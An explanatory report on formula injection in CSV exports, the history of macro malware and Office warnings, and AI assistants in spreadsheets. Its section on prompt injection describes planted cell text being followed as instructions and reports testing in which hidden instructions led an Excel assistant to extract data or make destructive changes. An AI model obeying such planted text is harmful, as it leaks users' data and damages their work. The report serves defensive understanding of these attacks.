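# Spreadsheet injection, macro malware and spreadsheet error: what the record shows about delegating the work to AI

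## Why can a spreadsheet cell act as an instruction?

A spreadsheet program, such as Microsoft Excel, Google Sheets or LibreOffice Calc, stores tables of information and calculates with them. Its files are called workbooks, and each contains one or more sheets, which are grids of cells. A cell can hold a number, a date or text, which the program displays. It can also hold a formula, which is an instruction that the program carries out, showing the result in place of the formula. A household budget might list twelve monthly costs in a column, with a formula underneath that adds them up. A person looking at the sheet normally sees thirteen numbers, with no sign that a formula produced the last one.

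This mixture has caused several kinds of trouble. People write wrong formulas and act on the results. Attackers have sent out workbooks containing malicious programs, known as macro malware. In 2014, security researchers described formula injection, also called CSV injection, in which an attacker plants text in ordinary data and a spreadsheet program later runs it as a formula. Since 2024, software companies have also released AI assistants for spreadsheets, which are language models that read a workbook and answer questions about it or edit it. These assistants take instructions in ordinary language, so ordinary text in a cell could act as an instruction too.

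### What a workbook can do

Most formulas refer to other cells. When someone changes one of the monthly costs, the program recalculates the total, then every formula that uses the total, and so on. By default it does this immediately, without a prompt. One edit can therefore change results on sheets that the person or AI assistant making it never opened. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advertises that its Excel assistant changes values while leaving formulas intact, so that dependent cells recalculate. Microsoft supports editing by its own assistant, Copilot, only while Excel is set to calculate automatically, so Excel calculates a formula as soon as Copilot enters it.

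Most of the built-in functions used in formulas work only on the values they receive. They add, average, compare or look something up. A few are network-capable, meaning they contact an outside server when the program calculates them, for instance to fetch an exchange rate or a picture. These requests can also send information out. *CWE 1236*, a guide for programmers on preventing formula injection, lists data loss through external requests among the dangers of a planted formula.

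A macro is a small program stored in the workbook. While a formula returns a value to its own cell, a macro can change the whole file and act on the computer where the file is open.

Workbooks also hold data that their readers do not see. A user can hide rows, columns or entire sheets, and a summary table may carry a stored copy of the records behind it. Someone who emails a one-page summary may also be sending the full customer list. A program that reads the file directly can find all of this.

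### How plain text becomes a formula

Organisations often move tables between programs as CSV (comma-separated values) files. A CSV file is plain text with one record on each line and commas between the fields, and almost any program can write one. The format was in wide use for years before anybody documented it formally. *Common Format and MIME Type for Comma-Separated Values (CSV) Files* (Shafranovich, 2005) set down the rules that most programs seemed to follow. They cover line breaks, commas, an optional header row, and the double quotes around a field that contains a comma. None of the rules provides a way to mark a field as a number, text or a formula. Shafranovich wrote that CSV files contain "passive text data that should not pose any risks", with a theoretical exception for malicious binary data that exploits a bug in the receiving program.

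That description is accurate for the file, but the difficulty starts when a program opens it. The program has to assign each field a data type when it puts the field into a cell. Since the format doesn't specify the type, the program infers it from the characters. Digits become a number, and digits with slashes may become a date. A field that begins with an equals sign becomes a formula, because that is how people type formulas.

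Suppose a supplier of machine parts gives one of its products the code =20+15. In a CSV file, the code is six characters of text. When a clerk opens the file in a spreadsheet program, the cell shows 35, even though the supplier didn't intend the code as an instruction and nobody has attacked the file. If the clerk saves the table as CSV again, the program replaces the product code in the file with 35.

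Formula injection deliberately exploits the same guess. It requires a way for untrusted data, meaning content from someone the user has no reason to trust, to reach a spreadsheet. For example, a stranger fills in a field on a web form, the website stores the entry, and an employee later downloads all the entries as a CSV file. OWASP's *CSV Injection*, a reference page from a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, lists three things a planted formula can do. It can take over the computer, either by exploiting a flaw in the spreadsheet software or by relying on users to click through security warnings because the file came from their own website. It can also send out the contents of the spreadsheet or of others open at the time.

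Karl, Bettels and colleagues (2025), in *Comma Separated Vulnerabilities*, trace the weakness to the CSV format's failure to separate data from instructions. In a draft revision of the CSV specification, Shafranovich (2024) still described the files' contents as passive text, but added that some applications read certain characters at the start of a field as code or formulas, and advised users to filter those characters out. The draft expired in February 2025.

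OWASP and Google disagree about who should fix this. OWASP says the website that produces the file should neutralise risky fields before anyone downloads it. Google's *CSV formula injection*, a notice to people who report security bugs, says the program that opens the file should fix the problem, and that Google will not treat such exports from its own products as bugs. Google has the stronger argument about where the guess takes place. That is little help to an employee with the downloaded file, because the problem remains if the website and the spreadsheet maker each leave it to the other.

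Excel's own workbook format records whether each cell contains a formula or text, so a product code entered as text stays text when the next person opens the workbook. A spreadsheet can therefore keep data separate from instructions, but saving it as CSV removes that distinction.

### The assistants

An AI assistant usually sits in a panel beside the grid. The user types a request, and the assistant answers a question about the workbook, proposes a formula, or changes the workbook itself. The earlier products mainly answered questions and proposed formulas. Google (2024) made its Gemini side panel generally available in Google Sheets on 24 June 2024, to create tables, generate formulas and explain how to use the program. Microsoft (2024) made Copilot in Excel generally available on 16 September. It could also produce charts and highlight cells by rule.

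At first, Copilot could answer questions but often failed when a user asked it to act, because its models were too weak to command the applications, according to Microsoft's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026). On 29 September 2025, *Building Agent Mode in Excel* (2025), by a Microsoft employee who posts as tmobrien, introduced a mode in which the assistant plans a task and carries it out in steps. The mode reached general release on the web that December and on Windows on 27 January 2026, according to tmobrien's *Agent Mode in Excel is now generally available on desktop* (2026). By 22 April 2026, multi-step editing was the default for Microsoft's paying Copilot customers. Microsoft reported that attempts per user per week in Excel had risen by 67 percent over the previous month, but did not give the starting number.

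On the same day, Google (2026) announced that Gemini could build and edit entire spreadsheets from a single request, at first only in English and in the United States. Gemini draws on the web and the user's files, emails and chats, and shows the user a plan to approve before it builds.

Anthropic and OpenAI make models but no spreadsheet program, and both sell assistants that run inside other firms' software. Anthropic opened Claude for Excel to 1,000 initial users as a research preview, according to its *Advancing Claude for Financial Services*. The Decoder's *Anthropic opens Claude's improved Excel integration to all Pro subscribers* (2025) dates the preview to 27 October 2025. Access widened to all customers on three of the larger paid plans on 24 November, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, and to individual Pro subscribers in January 2026. The product has since reached general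 release, and Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook* describes how changing an assumption in Excel also updates a chart in an open presentation and a figure in an open memo. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Excel as a beta on 5 March 2026 and a version for Google Sheets on 22 April, and made both generally available on 5 May, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026). Free accounts now have access too, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*.

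Microsoft has also added a spreadsheet function that calls a language model. TechRadar's *No escape from AI now* describes the function, which was in beta when the article appeared. A user types it into a cell like any other function, with a written request and, optionally, references to other cells. The function sends these to the model and displays the reply as the cell's value. When the referenced cells change, recalculation calls the model again and updates the answer.

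### When the model takes data for an instruction

A language model receives its maker's standing instructions, the user's request and the workbook's contents as one run of text. Prompt injection is text in the material an assistant reads that the assistant follows as if its user had written it. Security researchers call it indirect when the text comes from an outside source such as a web page or a file. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to applications that combine trusted instructions and third-party data in one natural-language context, with no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them.

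An AI model can also treat data as an instruction, as the calculation engine, the part of the program that computes formulas, did with the product code. In a harmless example, a manager leaves a note in a cell asking a colleague to sort the list by surname. Weeks later, someone else asks an assistant to summarise the sheet, and the assistant sorts the list. The note doesn't begin with an equals sign, so the calculation engine does not run it, but the model treats it as a request.

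Prompt injection resembles formula injection but may be harder to prevent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained the difference using SQL injection, an older relative of formula injection in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to a database. An NCSC technical director, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, called SQL injection an example of a recurring problem in which systems handle data and instructions incorrectly. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A model's input has no such separation. Current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary", according to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over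 true nature of AI prompt injection* reported the conclusion of the agency's 8 December 2025 post, that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

Formula injection is like SQL injection in this respect. A program can check the first character of a field, and a workbook can mark a cell as text. Neither measure blocks an instruction written in plain English, because it is valid text under all the spreadsheet's rules.

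A planted sentence is also less dependable than a planted formula. Spreadsheet programs apply the equals-sign rule every time, whereas a model may ignore the sentence. Khodayari and colleagues collected about 15,000 injected instructions from public web pages and ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. The models complied in up to 8 percent of cases when they received a page as plain text, and in 0.2 to 1.1 percent when the input preserved the page's structure. Smaller models were the most susceptible to plain text. Because the instructions came from web pages and 54 recurring templates made up 95 percent of them, the results are weak evidence about an attacker who writes for a particular assistant and workbook. They do suggest that reducing a document to plain text, as CSV does to a table, makes a model more likely to follow instructions planted in it.

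The effect of a successful instruction depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. A formula can use only the spreadsheet program's functions, whereas an assistant can rewrite sheets and, in several of the products above, search the user's files or email. It can also write formulas, so a sentence that the file format correctly stores as text can lead the model to put a live formula in another cell. Anthropic tells customers to use Claude for Excel only with trusted spreadsheets because its testing found that hidden instructions could manipulate the assistant into extracting data or making destructive changes.

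### Amplified failures and new ones

Many of the failures that can occur with an AI assistant also occurred before assistants existed. A failure is new if it cannot happen without a model, and amplified if it existed without AI and the assistant changes its frequency, reach or visibility. Frequency is how often the failure occurs in a given amount of work, reach is how many cells, files or people it affects, and visibility is the chance that someone notices it before relying on the result.

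People have always written totals that leave out the last row of a column, so an assistant that does the same has not introduced a new kind of error, though it may have amplified an existing one. If it leaves out rows less often than people do but builds twenty sheets in the time a person needs for one, the error is rarer per formula but can end up in more sheets. Determining whether this has happened requires comparing the assistant's work with human work, not just counting the assistant's errors.

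The outcome of a failure is a poor way to tell whether it is old or new, because both kinds can cause the same harm. A data leak, in which a user's data is sent to an outside party without the user intending it, can result from a planted formula that the spreadsheet program calculates without any AI, or from a planted sentence that an AI assistant follows. If a planted sentence leads an assistant to write a formula that then contacts a server, the first step is new and the second is old, and a safeguard against either step would stop the leak.

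Some old failures may fall into neither class for a given product. Claude for Excel does not support macros, so it cannot write a faulty or malicious one into a workbook. A macro already in the file is still as dangerous as before to the person who opens it.

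## What has formula injection shown since 2014?

James Kettle, a researcher at the security firm Context, introduced formula injection in a blog post on 29 August 2014. *Comma Separated Vulnerabilities* (Kettle, 2014) described web applications that let staff download stored records as a spreadsheet. Those records often contain text that outsiders typed, such as survey answers and delivery addresses. In Kettle's example, a customer of an online shop enters a formula as the delivery address, and the shop stores it as ordinary text. An administrator then exports the recent purchases and opens the file in Excel, where the address appears as a link labelled as an error. If the administrator clicks it, the link sends the attacker's server the contents of two other cells, which may hold another customer's payment details.

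The customer could not open the purchase list, but the administrator could, and the formula runs on the administrator's computer, next to everyone else's records. Many later reports describe the same path, in which someone with few rights writes a value, a program exports it, and someone with more rights opens the export.

Kettle's post contained an example of each of the three harms on OWASP's list. The shop link is an example of a data leak. The second harm is a takeover of the computer through a flaw in the spreadsheet software. LibreOffice and Apache OpenOffice both supported an old Windows mechanism for passing data between programs, and a formula could use it to start any program. The software normally displayed a warning first, but when the formula was in a CSV file, the program started before the warning appeared. Context reported the flaw to both projects on 9 July 2014. LibreOffice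 released a fix the next day and OpenOffice on 21 August.

The third harm is a takeover that the user permits. Excel had no such flaw, and it displayed two prompts asking for the user's approval before it acted. Both included advice to refuse unless the user trusted the source of the file. The administrator had just downloaded the file from the company's own website, so by that test it was safe to click yes. The website was trustworthy, but the contents of one cell came from a stranger, and neither prompt showed that.

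### What a planted formula can do in each program

Kettle's data leak needed a click, and he suggested looking for one that didn't. *The Absurdly Underestimated Dangers of CSV Injection* (Mauer, 2017) described such a leak in Google Sheets. The planted formula sent the data out as soon as an administrator viewed the export, with no warning. It could also fetch data from other spreadsheets that the administrator had permission to read, if the attacker knew their identifiers. These identifiers appear in the spreadsheets' web addresses, which people often paste into emails and documents.

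In a 2025 study that borrowed Kettle's title, Karl and colleagues compared eight spreadsheet products, testing Excel both in a browser and on the desktop. They checked whether a formula could join the contents of many cells into one piece of text, contact an outside server, or run commands on the computer. Joining cells lets a formula send a whole table in a single request.

| Program | Joins many cells | Contacts an outside server | Runs commands |
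|---|---|---|---|
| Excel, browser | Yes | Yes | No |
| Excel, desktop | Yes | Yes | On Windows only |
| LibreOffice | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenOffice | No | Yes | No |
| Google Sheets | Yes | No | No |
| Zoho Sheets | Yes | No | No |
| Apple Numbers | Yes | No | No |
| OnlyOffice | Yes | No | No |
| Airtable | No | No | No |

The worst outcome, running commands, is therefore possible in only one program on one operating system, and it depends on a feature missing from Microsoft's documentation. Data can leak in more places. The result for Google Sheets conflicts with Mauer's. Google may have blocked that route in the eight years between the tests, or they may have used different functions.

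PortSwigger's *Web servers are vulnerable to spreadsheet-based attacks, new research indicates* reported research by Jake Miller showing that a planted formula can run on web servers as well as on employees' computers.

### About 300 known flaws

MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue of common programming weaknesses, drafted an entry for formula injection in November 2019 and published it as *CWE 1236* in February 2020, more than five years after Kettle's post. The entry gave people who record software flaws a common label for formula injection, so recorded cases can be counted.

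Public databases probably list about 300 distinct formula injection flaws. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Formula Elements in a CSV File*, a page in a public database run by the Luxembourg incident-response centre CIRCL, had 440 records on 16 October 2026. CIRCL's page of the same name had 419 on 4 September. Both totals overstate the number of flaws because the databases mix CVEs, the numbered entries in the main international register of software flaws, with GitHub advisories about the same flaws. For example, a flaw in the event-ticketing program alf.io has a GitHub advisory in GCVE that gives the CVE number as an alias. Of two unofficial sites that count only CVEs, cve.yack.one had 319 in July 2026 and vuln.today had 278 in November.

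Many of the affected products are WordPress plugins for contact forms and bookings, but the list also includes software from SAP and IBM. In Zoho's password manager, the flaw was in the feature that exports passwords. Untrusted data can also come from sources other than web forms. In a flaw that MongoDB disclosed in August 2026, a person with permission to write to a database could give part of it a name that ran as a formula when an operator later opened a routine report. In another flaw, from November 2026, a user of Coupa's purchasing software could do the same with the name of a tender.

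A list of flaws shows that formula injection occurs in both small plugins and large commercial systems, but not what share of programs that export CSV files are vulnerable. The total also depends on how many people look for flaws and whether organisations accept their reports, which several now refuse to do.

### The Braunschweig study

Karl and colleagues, at the Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany, tried to measure the problem by searching every program in a set. They built a tool called CSVScan, which examines a program's source code without running it. The search is difficult because the attack involves two parts of a program that may be far apart in the code. One part saves a customer's address to a database, and the other, perhaps months later, reads the database and writes the export.

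CSVScan therefore works in two phases. In the first, it finds the kinds of stored record that users can fill with their own text. In the second, it looks for code that writes any of those records to a CSV file. If it finds such code, the application has a complete path from a user's input to an export. In a web shop called Shopme, CSVScan found 16 routes into the database and 4 routes from there into CSV files.

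The team began with 156 open-source Java repositories (collections of source code), which yielded 107 applications. The researchers could build 66 of them, and the tool could analyse 45. Eight had a complete path. The researchers then checked whether an attacker could exploit that path, and found four applications vulnerable in realistic conditions, meaning that a user with few rights could attack one with more. They ruled out some applications because these had no separate user roles, and so no more privileged user to attack, and others because only a number could reach the exported field.

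Four of the 45 applications, about 9 percent, had the flaw in a usable form. The 45 were not a random sample, because each application had to be public, written in Java, possible to build and simple enough for the tool. None were commercial systems of the kind that banks and governments buy. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 2 to 21 percent. The tool may also have missed some paths, which would make four an undercount. The study is good evidence that developers still ship the flaw more than a decade after Kettle described it, but it does not give a rate for business software in general.

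The study's result for libraries applies more widely, because most programmers produce CSV files with a library, a ready-made component, instead of writing their own code. The team examined four that the Java applications used: Apache Commons CSV, FastCSV, OpenCSV and SuperCSV. None had protection against formulas, so a programmer who uses one of them and has never heard of formula injection will produce unprotected exports by default.

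### Why cleaning the export is awkward

The obvious remedy is to neutralise risky entries when the program writes the file. Kettle suggested putting an apostrophe in front of any entry that begins with an equals sign, so that the spreadsheet program treats it as text. OWASP now lists six risky opening characters, including plus, minus and the at sign. It recommends enclosing every field in double quotes, putting an apostrophe at the start and doubling any quotation marks inside. Quotation marks and separators matter because an attacker can use them to end one cell early and begin another.

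Harmless data can also begin with these characters. A minus sign starts every negative number, and a plus sign starts an international telephone number. In April 2016, Tazuwk reported in *CSV export vulnerable to formulae injection (again)* that exports from Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug-tracking program, could still carry working formulas. An earlier repair had dealt only with the equals sign. A Mozilla developer searched the organisation's own database and found 1,178 bug titles, about one in a thousand, that began with one of four risky characters. Neutralising those characters would alter all of these titles in every export, although the people who wrote them presumably meant no harm.

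Programs also differ in whether they show the added character. According to Kettle, Excel hides the apostrophe. The Bugzilla developers noted that LibreOffice displays it, and chose a leading space instead. One of them objected that some later program might trim the space and restore the formula.

The damage can spread when another program reads the file. Archer, which sells risk-management software, refuses to neutralise its exports for this reason. Its *Applies to formula injection into CSV files* (2020) warns that changed entries can cause duplicate records when customers reimport the file. Suppose a supplier's record is identified by a telephone number that starts with a plus sign. The export adds an apostrophe before the number, a clerk corrects the supplier's address and reimports the file, and the system creates a second record because it finds no supplier with that exact number.

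Aikido's *Improper Neutralization of Formula Elements in a CSV File* (2025) reports that the formula-escaping option in csv-stringify, a JavaScript library, missed some dangerous characters until version 6.6.0. MITRE rates neutralising entries as moderately effective and says no solution is perfect because spreadsheet products behave differently.

A website can avoid part of the problem by exporting a workbook instead of a CSV file, but it still has to mark each cell correctly as text or formula. A 2023 flaw in an SAP product let an authorised user insert formulas in a downloaded Excel document.

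### Who should fix it?

Kettle argued that every application that puts users' text into a spreadsheet is responsible for making it safe. Many companies have rejected reports made on that basis. Google argues that the program opening the file should apply the fix, and does not believe that the risk seriously affects its users. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, agreed with Google and gave one such report its lowest priority, according to a post on the Bugtraq mailing list. HackerOne, a competitor of Bugcrowd, lists CSV injection in its *Standard Ineligible Findings* among theoretical flaws without demonstrated real-world impact. Its customers may close reports of such flaws as invalid except in rare circumstances.

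WPScan's *A Note On CSV Injection Reports* says that formula injection is clearly a security risk. But WPScan, which catalogues flaws in WordPress plugins, stopped accepting reports where the only danger comes from another program interpreting the text, because spreadsheet makers created the problem by treating text as formulas. It may still accept a report if the plugin itself misreads the data, for instance if planted line breaks could create a new administrator account when a website imports the file.

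In *Should We Care About Formula Injection?*, Turecek collects maintainers' reasons for refusing a fix and argues against them. One maintainer wrote that an attacker could achieve the same thing by emailing someone a malicious CSV file. But an employee has much less reason to suspect a download from the company's own system than a stranger's attachment, which is why Kettle's third example worked. Archer acknowledges in its own refusal that users may trust a file because it came from an internal application. Another maintainer objected that neutralising would disrupt people who process the files with safe software, and the duplicate records show that this disruption does happen. Turecek suggests that developers who decide against a fix at least warn their users.

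Some projects have handled reports of formula injection inconsistently. Mozilla paid a reward for the first Bugzilla report because, at the time, the formula could run a program without any warning. It refused to pay for the 2016 report because Excel had displayed warnings and the user had ignored them. The developers insisted that the fault was Excel's but repaired Bugzilla anyway. Mozilla also rejected shahmeerbond's *Command Injection using CSV export*, a similar report about its email program. The security team of OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services, declined to treat a 2024 report about its dashboard as a vulnerability because it had already turned down a comparable one. In August 2026 the makers of Velociraptor, a tool for investigating computer break-ins, published an advisory about its exports because users so often open them in Excel, though they said it was unclear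 whether the flaw was in Velociraptor or in Excel.

A library could protect many applications at once, but its developers cannot know whether a given file is meant for a person with a spreadsheet or for another database, so an optional setting is more practical than a compulsory one. Even so, libraries have started to receive blame. An August 2026 CVE lists exceljs, a JavaScript library, as the flawed product because it writes formulas to CSV files unaltered.

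Shafranovich's draft specification leaves protection to users, which is the weakest option. Few office workers would know how to filter a CSV file, and the approval prompts do not identify the cell that a stranger wrote. MITRE rates protections in the spreadsheet program as "limited" because they often depend on people opening files safely.

That objection does not apply to a safe default. According to WPScan, LibreOffice now leaves formulas in an imported CSV file as text unless the user switches on an option to evaluate them. This protects the user whatever the website did, and it leaves the data unaltered for other programs. People who deliberately keep formulas in CSV files would have to turn the option on. Microsoft eventually made a comparable change to Excel, which now blocks macros in files from the internet by default. These are strong reasons to fix the problem in the spreadsheet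 program, but a website's owner cannot make that fix or choose which program the staff use. Until Excel leaves imported formulas as text by default, the approach that protects people is to clean the export, as Mozilla does even though it blames Excel.

### How often have attackers used it?

Attackers have used formulas in CSV files. *Security Awareness* (2022), a notice from WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among water utilities, described emails that posed as payment advice and linked to a malicious CSV file. Excel showed a security notice when the file was opened, and the attack then installed BazarBackdoor, a program that gives criminals remote access to a computer and can lead to theft and ransomware. Cyware reported that researchers had seen 102 companies affected within two days, as well as government victims.

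These victims downloaded the file from the attackers' own web pages. The campaign confirms that attackers can take over computers in practice with a formula in a CSV file, and that some people will open such a file despite a notice. Most of the 300 recorded flaws concern a different route, in which the formula arrives in a file exported from a trusted website.

There is very little public evidence of real attacks by that route. The American cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. None of the 278 CVEs that vuln.today counted in November 2026 was on the list, although 95 had a published demonstration. CISA also assesses new CVEs individually, and it recorded no exploitation of the exceljs, MongoDB or Velociraptor flaws. But it made those assessments within three days of publication, so they don't cover later use.

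These attacks would also be hard to notice. The website's records would show an ordinary form entry and an ordinary download by an employee. The leak would be a single web request from the employee's computer, which an investigator would have to connect to one cell in a file that may since have been deleted. Some attacks have probably gone unrecorded, but a widely used method would probably have left at least a few public cases in twelve years. HackerOne's description of the flaw as theoretical fits the record better than the high severity scores of many of the CVEs.

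If an AI assistant inserts a harmful formula into a workbook, the result may be the same as in Kettle's shop. But few incidents are known, so there is no established rate of earlier attacks against which to measure an increase due to AI.

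## What did macro malware teach about warnings and defaults?

Attackers have used macros far more than formula injection, and the public record of macro attacks goes back to 1995. For most of that time, Office displayed a warning when a file contained macros and let the user decide whether to run them. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet without offering that choice. Counts of attacks from those years give some idea of what each policy achieved.

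### The first macro viruses

A macro virus is a macro that copies itself into other documents. Concept, the first to spread, appeared in August 1995 and infected Microsoft Word. According to Trend Micro's *20 Years of Macro Malware*, some of Microsoft's own CDs contained it. Apart from copying itself, it only displayed a box with the number 1. The Independent's *Following the wrong script* reports an industry rumour that a Microsoft contractor was responsible, which Microsoft never confirmed.

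In July 1996 Microsoft learned of Laroux, a virus that copied itself between Excel workbooks but did not change their data. Microsoft's *The MS Excel Virus Search 1.2 Add-In* (1996) introduced a tool that removed it. When a user opened any other workbook with macros, the tool warned of the risk and offered three choices: remove the macros, open the file as it was, or open it without the macro that starts automatically. Microsoft planned to build the same warning into Excel 97, due in January 1997.

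Microsoft wrote that December that very few customers had reported infections. Thirteen months later, Laroux was the second most reported virus in the world, according to *Macro Virus Update* (1998), a bulletin from CIAC, the US Energy Department's computer incident team. CIAC counted more than 1,000 macro viruses and variants. The most common one caused over five times as many incidents as the most common of the older viruses, which infect programs. People exchange documents much more often than programs, and macro viruses were easy to write and modify. Most of the common ones did no damage, but Wazzu sometimes moved a few words to random places in a document, where a reader might not notice the change.

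Antivirus programs could not keep up with the new variants, so CIAC recommended Microsoft's warning as well. CIAC also pointed out that the warning detected macros, not viruses. Many legitimate files contained macros, so the user had to decide whether a file was safe, and the warning did not help with that decision. The prompts on imported CSV files had the same problem.

### Melissa

Melissa, a Word virus, began to spread on Friday 26 March 1999. It emailed itself to the first 50 entries in the user's address book, so each message appeared to come from a colleague or friend. The text described the attachment as a document the recipient had asked for. CERT/CC (1999), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that responds to computer attacks, found that Melissa used Word's macros as Microsoft had designed them and exploited no new flaw.

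Word's macro warning was on by default, according to Microsoft (1999), so most victims must have opened the document and allowed its macros to run. Melissa then lowered Word's security settings, so that one mistaken click also turned off the warning for later files.

Melissa reached more than 100,000 computers by the Monday. By May, CERT/CC (1999) had first-hand reports from over 300 organisations, one of which had received 32,000 copies of the email in 45 minutes. The final total was more than a million personal computers in North America, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges* (1999). The virus's author, David L. Smith, acknowledged more than $80 million in damage, a figure that comes from a plea agreement rather than an audit. He received 20 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's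 *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002).

We can't calculate from these numbers what share of people clicked through the warning, because nobody counted those who refused, some users had already switched the warning off, and unpatched copies of Word 97 could run macros from a template without a warning. But the virus still spread across a continent in a weekend, even though it needed the user's permission on most computers.

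An Excel virus called Papa followed Melissa within three days. Its email contained the words "Disregard macro warning", and CERT/CC received few reports of the virus. Melissa's message did not mention the warning. A plausible reason to open the file, from somebody the recipient knew, may have been more persuasive than an instruction to ignore the risk.

In its May answers, CERT/CC advised people to disable macros by default. Microsoft took 23 years to disable them by default for files from the internet in a way that users could not undo with one click.

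### Redesigning the warning

Meanwhile, Microsoft kept changing its macro warnings. *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros* (Dormann, 2016), a CERT/CC blog post, compared the warnings in successive versions of Office.

| Office version | Information about the risk | How the user could proceed |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | Clear statement that macros can be harmful | Disable macros, enable them, leave the file closed, or read more |
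| 2000, XP and 2003 | Less detailed | OK opened the file with macros off |
| 2007 | Vague bar, with a clear explanation one click away | Enable macros from the screen with the explanation |
| 2010 and 2013 | Bar with no mention of the consequences | One obvious button, which ran the macros |

Dormann called the 2010 design "a step backwards". Users could still read an explanation of the risk, but only by clicking a phrase in the bar that did not look like a link. Dormann himself did not notice the link until he had nearly finished writing his post.

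Macro malware declined after Microsoft introduced the default setting "Disable all macros with notification", according to a company statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Attacks Using Macro-Enabled Threats Jumped in December*. Threatpost reported that Microsoft's daily count of macro infections was close to zero until early December 2014. This quiet period is the best evidence that asking the user can work, but it is not strong evidence, because attackers may have had easier methods in those years.

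### Emails that asked for the click

The daily count then rose to just under 8,000 on 17 December 2014. The attackers sent emails with subjects such as invoices and payment details, mostly to people in the United States and Britain. Office still kept the macros off until the user turned them on, so the attackers focused on persuading people to enable them.

By March 2016, macros were used in 98 percent of the Office-targeted threats detected by Microsoft's email protection service for businesses, according to Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection*. Many of those attacks may have failed. In June the US government issued a public alert, CISA's *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* (2016). Dormann attributed the revival of macro malware partly to reliability. An attack on a software bug may work only on particular versions of Windows and Office,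 but macros are an Office feature and work almost everywhere.

Microsoft had added another barrier, Protected View, in 2010. It opens a risky file as read-only, with macros off, until the user chooses to leave that mode. Attackers responded by putting instructions for leaving it at the top of the document. Both barriers could fail because the attacker's text appeared on the same screen as the button for bypassing them.

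Habituation may also have contributed, since people tend to pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times without harm. Suppose an accounts clerk opens ten workbooks with legitimate macros every week. The clerk sees about 500 warnings a year and is right to click through all of them. A malicious workbook then produces an identical warning. Microsoft suggested in 2015 that users had become "so accustomed to clicking the Enable content or similar warning bars" that they felt confident in judging the risk, according to CyberCureME's *Now Microsoft Office 2016 can block macro malware attacks*. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a security company, made a similar point about users and warnings in TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default*.

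These are experts' explanations of a trend, not results of experiments. More persuasive emails or the single button introduced in 2010 would also explain why more people clicked. To isolate habituation, researchers would have to show people the same email and button and vary only how many warnings they had seen before. The cause matters for approval prompts in AI assistants, because better wording might help with an unclear prompt but would help less with one that appears fifty times a day.

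In 2016 Microsoft also gave administrators a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet, with no button in the document to override it. The setting protected only organisations whose administrators knew about it and switched it on. Dormann argued for restricting macros much more widely. He gave the example of a company with 10,000 employees, where only ten people, all in finance, need macros. Leaving macros available to everyone exposes the other 9,990 to risk without benefiting them.

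### Old features that stayed on

Most Office macros are written in a language called VBA. Excel also kept supporting an older kind, Excel 4.0 macros, which date from 1992 and consist of commands in cells. According to Techzine, attackers went back to Excel 4.0 macros after Microsoft enabled antivirus programs to scan VBA macros while they ran. Microsoft extended the scanning to Excel 4.0 macros in March 2021.

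In July 2021, Microsoft added an optional setting to restrict Excel 4.0 macros. Pidgeon (2022) announced for Microsoft, in *Excel 4.0 (XLM) macros now restricted by default for customer protection*, that the restriction had become the default. The new default had reached customers on the fastest update schedule in October 2021, and Microsoft planned to extend it to those on the slowest in July 2022. ThreatDown's *Microsoft is now disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default* observed that for three decades the alternative had been to persuade each Excel user to turn macros off.

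Microsoft took longer to disable Dynamic Data Exchange, the old Windows mechanism behind the 2014 flaw in LibreOffice and OpenOffice. It added controls for switching the mechanism off in Excel in January 2018, stopped it from starting other programs in newer Office 365 versions in August 2019, and disabled it in every supported version of Excel in January 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). Karl and colleagues could still run commands from a formula in desktop Excel in 2025, so the change did not stop every attack of this kind.

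Few people probably needed either feature by then. But while both were on by default, an attacker could use them against people who had never heard of them.

### The 2022 default

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would block VBA macros in files from the internet. Macros were already off by default, as Check Point Research's *the death of please enable macros and what it means* points out, but until the new policy users could turn them on with a single click.

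Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes how Office decides which macros to block. Windows attaches a label, called the Mark of the Web, to files that arrive from the internet, including browser downloads and email attachments. When somebody opens a labelled file that contains macros, Office blocks them unless the file is in a trusted folder, a trusted publisher signed the macros, an administrator's policy allows them, or the user enabled macros in that file before the default changed.

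The user then sees a banner with a "Learn More" button and no button to run the macros. The "Learn More" button opens a Microsoft article that is more specific than any of the earlier warnings. In it, Microsoft explains, for example, that no legitimate company requires a customer to open an Excel file to cancel an order. Users who still want to run the macros have to open the file's properties in Windows and tick a box marked "Unblock". An attacker can write instructions for that too, but the user has to leave the document and follow several steps.

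Some preview users received the change on 12 April, and a wider release began in early June. The change may have disrupted organisations that used macros for routine work such as collecting data, according to a TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Will Block Office Macros By Default Starting July 27*. In July Microsoft withdrew it, citing feedback, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) reported. Microsoft described the withdrawal as temporary and announced on 20 July that the rollout would resume, according to Sophos' *office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* (2022). Microsoft said it had made its instructions for users and administrators clearer, for instance about files on shared drives. The main release restarted on 27 July, and organisations on the slowest update schedule received it on 10 January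 2023.

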